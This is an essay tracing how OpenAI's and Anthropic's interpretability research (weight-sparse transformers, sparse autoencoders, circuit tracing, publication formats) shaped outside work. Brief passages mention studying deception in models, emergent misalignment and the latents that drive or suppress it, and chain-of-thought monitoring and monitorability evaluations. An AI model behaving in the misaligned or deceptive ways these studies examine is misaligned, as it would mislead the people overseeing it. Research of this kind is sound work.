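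2. In a later layer, the attention head uses the first neuron as its key. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head uses the second neuron as its value, so it copies a positive or negative number to the last token.
4. A positive number makes the model predict a closing double mark, and a negative number makes it predict a single one.

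The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers thought someone could probably have understood the circuit even without starting from the task.

Another circuit predicts one closing square bracket at the end of a Python list, or two if the list is inside another list. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the earlier tokens. If the average is high enough, it predicts two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. Two brackets among ten tokens average 0.2, but two among 100 average only 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten.

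The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists. Extra opening brackets in a comment also made it close a simple list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the long-list mistake too, which suggests that they use a related method. Predicting these failures from the circuit is stronger evidence of understanding than circuit size, because the circuit had not been built to explain those inputs. But the bracket circuit's channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubted that they could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. They could only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type.

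### Bridges, cost and scale

A readable model of Python code is of limited use for understanding an existing language model, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model to copy a dense model's computations. They connected the two models at each stage with a bridge, made up of an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions.

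If the bridge works, researchers can find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it and send the change across to the dense model. In a test with a small dense model, they switched the sparse model's quotation mark node from "double" to "single", and the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers called both results preliminary.

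The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better software could reduce this, but AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered at random do little to speed them up. Gao and colleagues conclude that their models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still listed both problems.

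OpenAI's researchers suggest building a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, the company's 2020 language model, in the hope that the same kinds of circuit appear in larger systems. Alternatively, they suggest building a bridged sparse model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) called the project "a very ambitious bet". When leogao (2025) announced *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on the AI Alignment Forum, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach would scale, since a model's goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. The researchers acknowledge that complex behaviour may have no simple description.

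### What outsiders did with sparse models

This project came closest to giving outside researchers a new question to study. It had precedents, since Anthropic had tried to train more interpretable transformers in 2022 and people had been training sparse networks for other reasons for years. Superposition, its explanation for why single neurons respond to unrelated things, was also a familiar idea. But OpenAI released its models, circuits and code, and in 2026 several groups took up questions the project had raised.

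Jacob Drori, then in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, replicated the main results but argued in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. A pruned circuit can solve a task using a computation that the full model doesn't normally use. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. Their circuits did not fully pass a stricter test, in which the other nodes take the varied activations they have on other text instead of being frozen at their averages. The successful predictions about brackets are evidence that the bracket circuit is faithful, but they don't show whether the circuits for other tasks are.

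Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand a single weight without choosing a task first. They set each weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules describing those places, such as "the token is a number in the 200s".

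To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero except where the rule applied, and calculated how much of the lost performance returned. This is the recovery. They then did the reverse, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply, and called the result the inverse. The score is

**score** = the smaller of **recovery** and 1 − **inverse**

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1, and the score is 0.8. A weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to count as interpretable, and its rule may apply to at most half of the text. In the strictest test, the weight's average score also had to hold up on ten more samples of text.

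| Model | Nonzero weights that passed the strictest test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Sparsity made the weights about six times more likely to pass. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model failed. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the rules on the same text that produced them, 37.3% passed for OpenAI's model and 12.0% for Pythia. Testing on extra samples therefore removed many false successes, especially in dense models.

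Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, give OpenAI's result as a reason for their own question, which is whether researchers can add sparse connections to a model after training. That is direct evidence of agenda-setting. OpenAI had also named extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one way around the cost. Yan and colleagues replace a weight matrix **W** with the product of two sparse matrices:

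**W** ≈ **AB**

A new set of units sits between **A** and **B**. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can turn these units on and off to find circuits, as Gao and colleagues did with nodes, but without training a new model from scratch.

They replaced all 48 attention and neuron weight matrices in GPT-2 Small this way. After some fine-tuning, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start with the same number of nonzero weights. Their method used 20.6 million tokens, and the sparse training used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the circuits were about equally good. On the other two, removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model did almost no damage, whereas the new method's circuits still passed.

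However, about 68% of the weights were zero in this comparison, against about 99.9% in OpenAI's sparsest models, so the comparison doesn't show that the method that uses less compute can produce circuits as simple as the one for quotation marks. Yan and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, but replaced only one of its matrices. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which also cites the OpenAI paper, tries another way of avoiding sparse training from scratch, which is further training a finished model to concentrate the circuit behind a behaviour.

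## Did this work shape outside research less than Anthropic's?

Outside researchers widely adopted OpenAI's interpretability methods, and by that measure OpenAI does not clearly trail Anthropic. But from about 2022, these researchers took more of their questions from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Most of the evidence for this comes from reviews, reading lists and joint projects, because there is no good comparison of citations.

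### Anthropic's main papers

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes long articles and regular collections of smaller updates on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The early articles studied small transformers and described induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Marie Curie" appears in a text and "Marie" appears again later, an induction head makes "Curie" more likely to be predicted next.

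*Toy Models of Superposition* followed in September 2022. Researchers had already discussed superposition, including in *Zoom In*, but Anthropic's team trained very small networks in which they could watch it happen. Superposition appeared when each feature was rarely active. The article also listed three ways to deal with it. Researchers could train models without superposition, search a finished model for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at once (dictionary learning), or combine the two approaches.

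A year later, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues reported that training models to have sparse activations had failed. Even when they allowed only one neuron to fire at a time, individual neurons still had several meanings. Standard dictionary learning had problems with overfitting, so they settled on the sparse autoencoder, which they described as a weak form of dictionary learning. They preferred it because it can handle very large amounts of data and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

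Bricken and colleagues also described a good decomposition as one in which people can tell when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and in which the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description. The question was still open in early 2024, when an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread described features in an eight-layer model. The team kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true features".

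In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with autoencoders of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its activation, the model kept producing text about the bridge. Others responded to deception or to security flaws in code.

Anthropic turned from features to the connections between them in March 2025. Its circuit-tracing method has four steps:

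1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, it predicts the outputs of the model's neuron layers from their inputs, using a few latents at a time. Each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one.
2. They run a prompt and calculate how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the predicted token.
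3. They discard the weak contributions. The remaining network of latents and connections is the attribution graph.
4. They change some of the latents and check whether the model's answer changes as the graph implies.

In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), Johnny Lin, who runs the website Neuronpedia, examines how a model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". He suggests that the model first gets from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, Austin. When he suppressed the latents for "capital", the model answered "Texas". When he suppressed those for "Texas", it answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a latent for California produced "Sacramento". Lin calls this strong evidence for the proposed circuit but not proof.

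### Why citation counts would not settle the question

One test is to compare citations of similar papers from about the same time. OpenAI's 2023 article on explaining neurons can be compared with Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out five months later. The GPT-4 autoencoder paper by Gao and colleagues is an even closer match for Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, since it was released on 6 June 2024, only 16 days later. However, nobody appears to have published dated counts for these pairs from a single index, and totals from different indexes or months are not comparable.

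Even a careful citation count would probably be biased towards OpenAI in the 2024 pair, because citation indexes work best with journals, conferences and preprint servers. The OpenAI paper is on a preprint server, and Gao and colleagues also presented it as an oral at ICLR, a format given to a small share of papers. The other three works exist only as web pages. The count would therefore probably understate any Anthropic lead in that pair, and a small OpenAI lead would be weak evidence of greater influence. The 2023 comparison is fairer because both works are web articles, although OpenAI's has had five more months to collect citations.

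The problem with web pages shows up in individual reference lists. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cites a 2022 AI Alignment Forum post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge with a volume number, 6, and page numbers, 12–13. Forum posts have neither. The page numbers may be a garbled form of the post's date, 13 December. An index that relies on such entries can easily count one work as several, or miss it.

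Papers also cite earlier work for different reasons. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents sparse autoencoders for one of Meta's Llama models, cites Anthropic, OpenAI and two other groups as examples of work on models with more than 8 billion parameters. The four groups share a single bracket, with one citation each, and these citations don't show who inspired the project.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* is more selective. Its short history of the field credits Cunningham and colleagues and *Scaling Monosemanticity* with bringing sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, and does not mention Gao and colleagues there. This is consistent with the view that Anthropic had more influence, but a single sentence is weak evidence. The sentence is also imprecise, since the model that Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied had 70 million parameters.

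Some influence doesn't show up in citations. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the most accessible introductions to the field were in blogs and lists. A student who chooses a project after reading a blog post may cite only the technical papers it recommends.

### Who used OpenAI's methods

The claim that OpenAI had less influence gets the least support from how widely other researchers adopted its methods. OpenAI's 2023 procedure for explaining neurons became a common starting point. Cunningham and colleagues, EleutherAI and Transluce all built on it, and Neuronpedia still offers a version. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, recorded 947 stars and 113 forks for OpenAI's code on 27 September 2024. Forks are the better measure of use, because a fork is a copy that someone can modify, while a star is little more than a bookmark. *Towards Monosemanticity*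 has no matching figure because Anthropic published advice on training autoencoders but not its training code.

Anthropic used OpenAI's procedure too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues had Claude explain latents and then predict their activations from the explanations, and they credited the approach to OpenAI's article. Anthropic was a rival with its own programme and language models, so it had little reason to borrow the method unless it found it useful.

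Outside researchers also adopted TopK. Gao and colleagues had not invented the rule, but they released trained autoencoders, a tool for viewing them, and code. EleutherAI followed their recipe in its software for training autoencoders, which it used on Meta's Llama 3. *Llama Scope* uses a modified form of TopK for its 256 autoencoders. Heap and colleagues used TopK in their experiments on random models.

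In 2024, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda introduced BatchTopK, which replaces TopK's fixed quota for each token with a limit across a group of tokens. With k = 2 and a group of three tokens, it keeps the six largest latents in the group, so one token might get four and the other two one each. Gao and colleagues had themselves pointed out that the fixed quota was a drawback. Researchers have since trained BatchTopK autoencoders on gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released openly in 2025. Neuronpedia listed that model among its additions in November 2025.

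Anthropic's best-known later work, its circuit-tracing project, used JumpReLU instead of TopK. JumpReLU keeps a latent only if its value exceeds a threshold learned for that latent during training. It came from Google DeepMind, so by 2025 OpenAI's design was one of several good options. The choice between them had more effect on the quality of the results than on which questions researchers asked.

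Other groups have also taken up Anthropic's work, and this uptake grew quickly in 2025. Lin reports that Anthropic open-sourced its circuit-tracing tools and spent "significant time" helping other organisations, including his, to use them properly. Goodfire made an independent attempt at circuit tracing in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Its researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens of web text, with 49,152 latents for each of the model's 12 layers, or 589,824 in total. For simplicity, they used plain ReLU instead of JumpReLU.

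The replication used Anthropic's method on an OpenAI model. Many well-known interpretability experiments used OpenAI's GPT-2, including a 2022 study of the circuit it uses to predict which person in a sentence should receive something. Outsiders cannot study Anthropic's Claude models in this way because their weights are private. OpenAI's open models have therefore influenced outside research by giving researchers models to study, but the researchers' questions came from elsewhere.

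### Whose questions researchers worked on

The best evidence on agendas comes from documents in which many researchers set out what the field should study. In January 2025, 29 researchers published a joint review of this kind, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). It divides reverse-engineering a network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, working out what each part does, and checking whether those explanations are right. It calls sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, the most popular approach to the first step.

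This is close to the programme in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which opens by saying that the first step is to identify the right components to analyse. The review cites OpenAI's papers on neuron explanations and autoencoders alongside Anthropic's work. OpenAI's TopK method helps with the first step and its automatic explanations help with the second, but neither paper supplied the overall plan.

Three of the review's authors list Anthropic as their affiliation and none lists OpenAI. This overstates the difference, because two people who had shaped OpenAI's research also helped write this agenda, though not as OpenAI employees. Jeff Wu, one of the three who list Anthropic, co-wrote both OpenAI papers and did his work on the review before he joined Anthropic. William Saunders, according to OpenAI, came up with the initial method for simulating and scoring neurons in 2023.

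A second joint document, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*, came out in August 2025, co-written by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. It covers extensions of Anthropic's circuit tracing and possible future directions. According to Lin, four teams split the work of developing, training and testing 11 types of transcoder on several models. They also released cross-layer transcoders for two small open models and a library that lets people train their own on modest hardware.

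Four organisations besides Anthropic, including a direct competitor, had their own researchers study questions that circuit tracing raised. This is stronger evidence of Anthropic's influence than OpenAI's absence from the project, which proves little because the project was about Anthropic's method and Anthropic was a co-author. None of OpenAI's interpretability publications seems to have led to a joint project of this size. However, Lin is not a neutral source, because Neuronpedia hosts the tools and Anthropic had helped his team.

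*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, has more than 20 authors, one of them affiliated with Anthropic and none with OpenAI. Its table of contents lists three case studies of induction heads, in the chapters on extracting features, finding circuits and studying how models learn. It also lists sections on superposition, cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders, another Anthropic method, which looks for features that persist across layers. Weight-sparse training, the subject of OpenAI's 2025 project, is one of five topics in a section on models that are interpretable by design. But the survey divides the field into six research orientations, and one of them is automated interpretability, the goal of OpenAI's 2023 neuron project. Other groups also pursued that goal.

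Tables of contents show how much space a topic gets, but not whose work led to its inclusion. Reading lists reach newcomers closer to when they choose a subject. Neel Nanda's are probably the best known, and he also supervises a fellowship that accepts people with no research experience. In an update to his first list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, he put *Towards Monosemanticity* in the top priority group and OpenAI's neuron paper in the third, under "Expanding Understanding". In his second list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (2024), he calls *Towards Monosemanticity* "the foundational work in applying SAEs to models to find interpretable features" and praises its writing and training tips.

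Nanda worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind, so his ranking isn't independent evidence of what the whole field thinks. University teaching is a partial check on it. Atkinson and Feucht used OpenAI's neuron paper in a December 2024 class on automated interpretability and called the team behind it "departed but not forgotten." They put OpenAI at the start of one topic, whereas Nanda lists *Towards Monosemanticity* as required reading for everyone.

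Anthropic's work also reached some policymakers. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the AI-safety organisation Palisade Research, published a summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity* compiled from notes for discussions with policymakers and think tanks. This does not show that the result changed anyone's research. Funders' calls for proposals would be better evidence of that, because they state, before the research begins, which questions funders want studied. Nobody seems to have compared such calls with the two companies' publications.

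### Did Anthropic simply publish first?

The difference in influence might come mostly from the order of the work and have little to do with the companies themselves. Perhaps Anthropic published first and supplied the concepts, and OpenAI then improved the tools. The publication dates support part of this explanation.

| Date | Publication | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | *Zoom In*, which proposes superposition | OpenAI |
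| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Anthropic |
| December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun and Millidge's post on sparse autoencoders | Outside both |
| May 2023 | GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons | OpenAI |
| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues' sparse autoencoders | Outside both |
| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* | Anthropic |
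| June 2024 | Sparse autoencoder on GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Circuit tracing | Anthropic |

OpenAI's first paper on sparse autoencoders came eight months after Anthropic's and built on Anthropic's design. Three of its four tests of the latents (explanations, effects and language-model loss) also resemble the conditions Bricken and colleagues set in Anthropic's paper. This overlap suggests that Anthropic influenced OpenAI's agenda as well as outside researchers', though both teams may have arrived at these questions separately, since they are natural ones to ask.

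In the months before OpenAI's GPT-4 paper, Anthropic's team had already studied scaling by measuring how autoencoders improve with more computing power. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread recommended that other groups do similar analyses, because trends from small runs help in choosing the settings for expensive ones. OpenAI contributed a simpler design, a way to keep latents alive and much more thorough measurements. These were important improvements to a project that was already under way.

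But being first cannot explain everything, because Anthropic was not first with sparse autoencoders. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge described the approach ten months before *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Cunningham and colleagues published theirs 19 days before it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged both. If being first were enough, Nanda would have applied the phrase "foundational work" to one of these.

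*Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method further back, to research on sparse coding that goes back to 1996, when Bruno Olshausen and David Field tried to describe natural images with only a few active elements at a time. In 2021, a year before *Toy Models of Superposition*, Olshausen, Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer language model. Someone would probably have brought sparse autoencoders to language models by 2024 even if neither company had worked on them.

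Anthropic has a better claim to have supplied the reason for using sparse autoencoders. Three months after Anthropic named dictionary learning as one of three possible remedies for superposition, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published a post called *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. The outsiders' own title presents superposition as the problem and autoencoders as the solution, which supports Bricken and colleagues' statement that outsiders took up the method in response to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Sharkey also co-authored the paper by Cunningham and colleagues and was later the first author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. That review's emphasis on dictionary learning therefore reflects his own work as well as Anthropic's, but his work began with a problem that Anthropic had made prominent.

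So the argument from concepts is stronger than the argument from dates. It also changes what needs explaining, because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar skills and trained autoencoders of similar size within weeks of each other in 2024, but by then Anthropic had spent two years telling other researchers why this was worth doing.

### Questions that came from OpenAI

Outside researchers also took up OpenAI's questions, often ones that OpenAI had asked before Anthropic did. The 2023 neuron project is the clearest early example. Huang and colleagues severely criticised its explanations, but they accepted that it was worth asking whether ordinary language can describe what a neuron does. Transluce's work is even better evidence, because in 2024 it used OpenAI's method to describe every neuron in a Llama model after most of the field had moved on to sparse autoencoders.

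OpenAI's weight-sparse models of 2025 returned to an approach that Anthropic had publicly abandoned. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had concluded that changing a model's architecture could not rid it of neurons with several meanings. Their experiments limited how many neurons could be active, whereas OpenAI mainly limited the connections between neurons, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a researcher who relied on Anthropic's conclusion would probably not have tried OpenAI's method. Several outside groups have since adopted that approach, and others have investigated where OpenAI's persona features come from. Both areas of research are still much smaller and newer than the research on sparse autoencoders.

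OpenAI's largest contribution to outside research is the field of mechanistic interpretability, including its name. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Chris Olah's explanation of why he began using "mechanistic" when he started OpenAI's interpretability team. He wanted to distinguish its goal, to "understand how the weights of a neural network map to algorithms", from other kinds of interpretability. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague had dismissed all interpretability research after losing patience with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Olah hoped a different word would persuade such sceptics to reconsider.

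*Understanding AI from the Inside* says that the Circuits articles and earlier work on visualising features laid the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic took the word "circuits" for its website from the Circuits articles, and a 2026 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread still cites them. By the definition of agenda-setting used here, the OpenAI team of 2020 may have had more influence than any later group at either company. OpenAI therefore influenced the field less than Anthropic only in the years after Olah and several colleagues left.

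The seven introductions that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists as the most accessible show how much influence depends on individuals. Nanda wrote three of them, Sharkey was the first author of one, and Olah wrote or led the other three, at Google in 2018, OpenAI in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022. In a comparison between companies, only Olah's 2020 introduction counts toward OpenAI's influence.

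## How much did the form of publication matter?

OpenAI's Circuits articles of 2020 and Anthropic's later papers on language models are long web pages full of diagrams, published in series in which each article builds on earlier ones. After 2021, only Anthropic kept such a series going. If outside researchers take their questions from whoever lays out a research programme most clearly, the format could explain part of the difference in influence.

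### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

The format came from Distill, an online journal founded in 2017 for machine-learning articles with interactive diagrams. Olah was one of its editors, and his team at OpenAI wrote much of what it published. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten papers, and at least four came from that team: three Circuits articles and the one on multimodal neurons.

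In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year pause, which it now describes as indefinite. Olah and Cammarata drafted the announcement with two others. The volunteer editors had often spent 50 hours or more improving an early article, and several had burned out. They also had to coach authors whose work they might later reject, and critics accused them of using the journal to promote their own articles.

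Distill's editors founded the journal believing it would get institutions to take interactive articles seriously. After four years, they concluded that it made little difference, because open-minded institutions respected good articles wherever they appeared and conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. They thought the real obstacles were the effort and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills that such articles required. They recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, which was faster. But they warned that an article on one organisation's blog can seem to belong to that organisation, which may make collaborators elsewhere less comfortable.

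Anthropic's interpretability team set up its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, five months later. The team wrote on the home page that it would previously have submitted its work to Distill. By March 2024, the site listed 11 articles and essays and five collections of short updates, along with exercises, videos and a link to the original Circuits articles.

Much of this material would not have suited a conference. *Interpretability Dreams*, from May 2023, is an essay about what the team's research is meant to lay the foundations for. In Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, researchers share rough ideas with colleagues at other institutions and warn them to expect errors. In the April 2024 edition of *Circuits Updates*, the team asked readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said it would probably never write papers about some of them.

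The team also invites comments from outside researchers, and *Toy Models of Superposition* ends with several comments and replications. Distill had tried something similar in its discussion articles. Its editors found that reviewers put in far more effort when they felt their reviews mattered to other researchers.

*Towards Monosemanticity* shows how publishing in a series can help readers. In the introduction, Bricken and colleagues return to the three remedies for superposition from *Toy Models of Superposition* and explain why they chose one. They also link to an informal note on how superposition differs from another way of spreading information over neurons. A reader who found this work in October 2023 could quickly learn what the team had tried, what it had given up on and what it was still working on.

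### OpenAI's pages, papers and tools

OpenAI's interpretability team changed format from one project to the next. It published its 2023 neuron explanations as a single web page. The programmer Simon Willison recommended the page on his blog as a "fascinating interactive paper". According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is using GPT-4 to explain the behavior of large language models* (2023), the company put the code on GitHub for others to refine, although the tool was far from finished.

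Ten months later, OpenAI released the Transformer Debugger as a code repository with a set of videos. In the forum post that announced it, *Transformer Debugger* (Mossing, Bills and colleagues, 2024), the team described it as a tool for investigating the circuits behind specific behaviours of small language models. The videos apply it to a task on which researchers had already studied GPT-2 Small. For example, if the prompt is "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to", the model should continue with "Mary" and not "John". An investigation goes roughly like this:

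1. The user enters a prompt and asks why the model prefers one token to another, here "Mary" to "John".
2. The tool finds the neurons, attention heads and autoencoder latents that contribute to that preference.
3. For each one, it displays an automatically written explanation of what activates it most strongly.
4. The user switches one of them off, runs the model again and looks for a change in its answer.
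5. The user traces connections between the important ones to work out the circuit.

Users don't need to write code to use OpenAI's Transformer Debugger. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases Transformer Debugger tool* (2024) quotes OpenAI's Jan Leike calling it "a quick and easy way to discover circuits manually". The release also included a library for running GPT-2 models with their autoencoders and collections of the text that most activates each component. OpenAI thus gave outsiders software for working with sparse autoencoders three months before its paper on applying them to GPT-4.

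The Debugger addressed two limits of the 2023 method, which had not explained attention heads or the connections between neurons. The two projects were part of one research programme, but OpenAI released them separately, so a reader of the 2023 page could easily have missed the Debugger.

In June 2024, OpenAI changed format again and presented its GPT-4 autoencoder in a company post and a technical paper. OpenAI hoped the paper would "make it easier for researchers to train autoencoders at scale". It used much the same combination for its weight-sparse models, which Gao and colleagues also described in a paper for the 2026 ICML, a machine-learning conference. Readers can browse the neurons of that paper's sparse model on Neuronpedia, a site that OpenAI does not run.

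| Work | Form | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's neuron explanations, May 2023 | Single interactive page | Code, and explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL |
| Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, October 2023 | Article in a series | Feature browsers and advice on training |
| OpenAI's Transformer Debugger, March 2024 | Code repository and videos | The tool, a library for GPT-2 and its autoencoders, and activation data |
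| OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, June 2024 | Company post and conference paper | Code, autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and a feature viewer |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse models, November 2025 | Company post and conference paper | Models, circuits and code |

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic gave outsiders less to run themselves than OpenAI did. Bricken and colleagues let readers browse the latents of 90 autoencoders but did not publish their training code. The Transformer Circuits Thread had offered code for making interactive diagrams since 2021, but it only described Garcon, the team's software for studying large models, without releasing it. Anthropic did not open-source a major interpretability tool until its circuit-tracing project in 2025.

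### The Alignment Research Blog

OpenAI started a site for informal research updates on 1 December 2025. Naomi Bashkansky, of its Alignment team, explained why in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* (2025). When she joined in January 2025, she found more safety research than she had expected, but it "didn't really have a place to go". Much of it was too short or informal for the company's main blog, and most OpenAI researchers did not use LessWrong, the forum where she was writing.

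OpenAI's introductory post, *Hello World*, compared the blog to a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. Anthropic had already been publishing short updates for two and a half years. One commenter on Bashkansky's announcement was pleased that OpenAI seemed to be "following Anthropic's lead".

Two of the blog's first posts were about interpretability. Dupré la Tour and Mossing published one, on their attribution method, the day the blog opened. The other, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, is the kind of follow-up that often goes unnoticed, and an early version had appeared in an appendix to the persona paper. That paper had looked at latents that became more active in misaligned models. In the post, Dupré la Tour examined the 1,000 latents whose activity fell the most.

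The latent with the largest drop fires strongly on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. When he strengthened it in the misaligned models, both misalignment and incoherence fell below 1%. Many of the latents that restored good behaviour when strengthened caused little misalignment when he suppressed them in the original model. He concluded that they protect against misalignment, whereas the persona latents drive it.

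After that first month, the blog seems to have moved on to other subjects. In January, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, discussed a safety method that they compared with monitoring a model's chain of thought. In April, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released data and code for testing how well such monitoring works. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* is about whether training on stories of misaligned AI makes models misaligned. The front page of OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* has since featured a method for finding useful test conversations and an essay by Jakub Pachocki on the challenge of keeping AI aligned. This list is incomplete, but OpenAI still has no site devoted to its interpretability work.

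### Golden Gate Claude and the feature viewer

For about a day in May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one latent. Two weeks later, OpenAI published a website where visitors could look up latents from its GPT-4 autoencoder and read the passages that activated them.

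Willison thought this viewer was the most fun part of OpenAI's release. It had a button that opened a random latent, and one he found seemed to mix divine approval, talking to a doctor about medicines and reports to the Admiralty. But the viewer covered only 65,536 of the 16 million latents, about 0.4%. It also took its passages from a public text collection instead of OpenAI's own training data.

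Anthropic's demonstration was easier to understand because it let people see how a latent affects a model's behaviour. Visitors to OpenAI's site had to guess a latent's meaning from the text that activated it. OpenAI also announced its result a few weeks after Anthropic, and Willison introduced it as "similar" to Anthropic's.

Golden Gate Claude probably made Anthropic's research better known, but it came too late to explain why outsiders had taken up Anthropic's questions. When it was released in May 2024, outsiders had been working on superposition for more than a year and had already published sparse autoencoders of their own.

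### Was the format the cause?

Interactive pages alone cannot explain the difference in influence. OpenAI's 2023 article was also a long web page that let readers explore the results, and it came with more code than *Towards Monosemanticity* did.

A continuing series is a more plausible cause, because it shows readers which problems are still open and builds an archive they can use to answer each other's questions. In *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum discussion of the 2023 article, one reader asked why single neurons should be meaningful when a concept could just as well lie along some other direction. Another replied with links to two articles on the Transformer Circuits Thread, *Toy Models of Superposition* and a March 2023 article on why individual coordinates in a transformer seem to have special significance when theory suggests they should not. The reply used Anthropic's research to answer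 a question about OpenAI's method. This is only one exchange, and Anthropic's articles may have been useful simply because its team had studied the question.

The reaction to the site's launch in 2021 also suggests that the format helped attract readers. In *Transformer Circuits*, a forum user who had watched all the videos recommended them and praised the "interestingly novel format".

But work can be influential without a series or a website. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge introduced their sparse autoencoders in a forum post, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team also posts its informal updates on forums. A commenter on Bashkansky's announcement suggested that DeepMind consider a site like OpenAI's. A reply on DeepMind's behalf argued that a separate site does little for readers and mainly attaches the company's brand to the research. That might help research reach more people, whether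 or not it was good. The commenter then withdrew the suggestion. This is a reasonable argument against starting such a site, but a site could still increase influence, since researchers are more likely to take up questions they have heard of.

The effect of the format is also hard to separate from that of the people who used it. Olah helped to run Distill, led the Circuits articles at OpenAI and then published in the same style at Anthropic. If OpenAI had no comparable series after 2021, that may be because it had lost several of the people who liked writing one. Cammarata, who also helped draft Distill's announcement, worked on the 2023 neuron project, which may be why its write-up resembles a Distill article. Distill's editors themselves concluded that skilled authors mattered more than the venue.

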